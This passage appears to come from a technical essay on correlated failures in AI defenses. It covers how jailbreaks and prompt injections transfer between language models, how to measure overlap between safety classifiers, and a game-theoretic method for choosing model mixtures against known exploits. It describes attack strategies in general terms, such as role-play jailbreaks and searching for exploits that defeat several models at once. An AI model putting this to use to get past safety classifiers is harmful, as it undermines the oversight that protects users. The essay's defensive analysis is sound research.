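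An attacker may not need the key, however, because anyone with the factory network can copy the procedure, make many similar networks, and look for images that fool as many of them as possible. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the attacker can estimate θ for each image without seeing the car's networks, then use the image with the highest estimate. In 2021, Song and colleagues tested an attack of this kind and another that used the training data to find a single alteration for many images. They reported that their defense remained effective against both. Its resistance to stronger searches matters more than the transfer rate from the factory network, because an attacker with copies can still use the original exploit if the search finds nothing better.

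### Common causes of failure in language models

The same reasoning applies to language models, which are often trained on similar text and on each other's outputs. Developers who never share code may still produce models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. For example, any model trained to be helpful may have trouble refusing a harmful request placed in a role-play scenario with an innocent purpose.

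The competition data on prompt injections fit this explanation, since the few injections that defeated Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. An injection that defeats a very resistant model is probably hard for most models, just as one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is hard. But the overlap may also have arisen because contestants could adapt attacks from one model to another.

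A more specific cause of shared vulnerabilities may be training one model on another's answers. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment supports this, although side effects of training could also explain its result.

Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap machine-written code has led people to experiment with many versions of one specification. If a single language model writes all the versions, they come from one process, and the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts that they will fail together on the inputs that process is likely to get wrong. Using several models is a form of forced diversity, but it helps only as far as the models make different mistakes.

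A defender can use jailbreaks to repeat Knight and Leveson's comparison. Suppose two safety classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 jailbreaks and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, about 10 jailbreaks would get past both. If 80 do, the classifiers share most of their weaknesses, even if different companies built them. The comparison is fair only if the jailbreaks were not developed against either classifier, since a jailbreak developed against one is more likely to get past it.

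The defender can reduce the overlap in failures by choosing configurations that use different information or detect different properties of the text. For example, one classifier might receive only the request, while another also receives the answer. A perplexity filter flags improbable text, while a classifier flags text based on its meaning. These differences could plausibly lower the covariance between failures, but a jailbreak in ordinary language that produces a disguised answer could still defeat all of these defenses.

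### Choosing which configurations to keep

The number of companies represented in a set of models is a poor guide to the set's game value. The four-model table in *ContextualJailbreak* includes Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The table below gives the attacker's best success rate against the best mixture of each set, with all four exploits available.

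| Models in the set | Companies | Game value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B alone | 1 | 90.0% |
| Qwen and Llama | 2 | 93.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 77.4% |
| Llama and gpt-oss-120B | 2 | 63.2% |
| Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss-120B | 3 | 63.2% |
| Llama, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 2 | 61.6% |

Mixing Qwen with Llama is worse than running gpt-oss-120B alone, but mixing OpenAI's two models is considerably better. Adding a model from a third company to a mix of Llama and gpt-oss-120B doesn't help, while adding OpenAI's other model lowers the game value by 1.6 points, a difference too small to trust because the experiment used only 50 behaviors. The best pair still comes from two companies, so a different developer can be a good reason to test a model, but not to include it untested.

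A defender can rule out a candidate configuration without solving the whole game again. The defender finds the attacker's best probabilities for choosing among the known exploits against the current set, then calculates how often that mixture would defeat the candidate. If the rate is at least as high as the current game value, adding the candidate cannot help, because the attacker can keep using the same mixture.

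Against Llama and gpt-oss-120B, the attacker does best by using the exploit from Llama about 32 percent of the time and the one from gpt-oss-120B the rest. This mix succeeds 63.2 percent of the time against either model. Against Qwen, it would succeed 0.32 × 92 + 0.68 × 70 = 77 percent of the time, so adding Qwen would not help. Against gpt-oss-20B, it would succeed only 52 percent of the time, so that model may be worth adding.

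When a candidate passes, the defender still has to develop new exploits against it and against the enlarged set as a whole, then recalculate the game value. In this example, the exploit made for gpt-oss-20B always works on that model, which limits how often the defender can use the model and explains why the game value falls so little. A search for jailbreaks that defeat all three models at once could remove even that gain.
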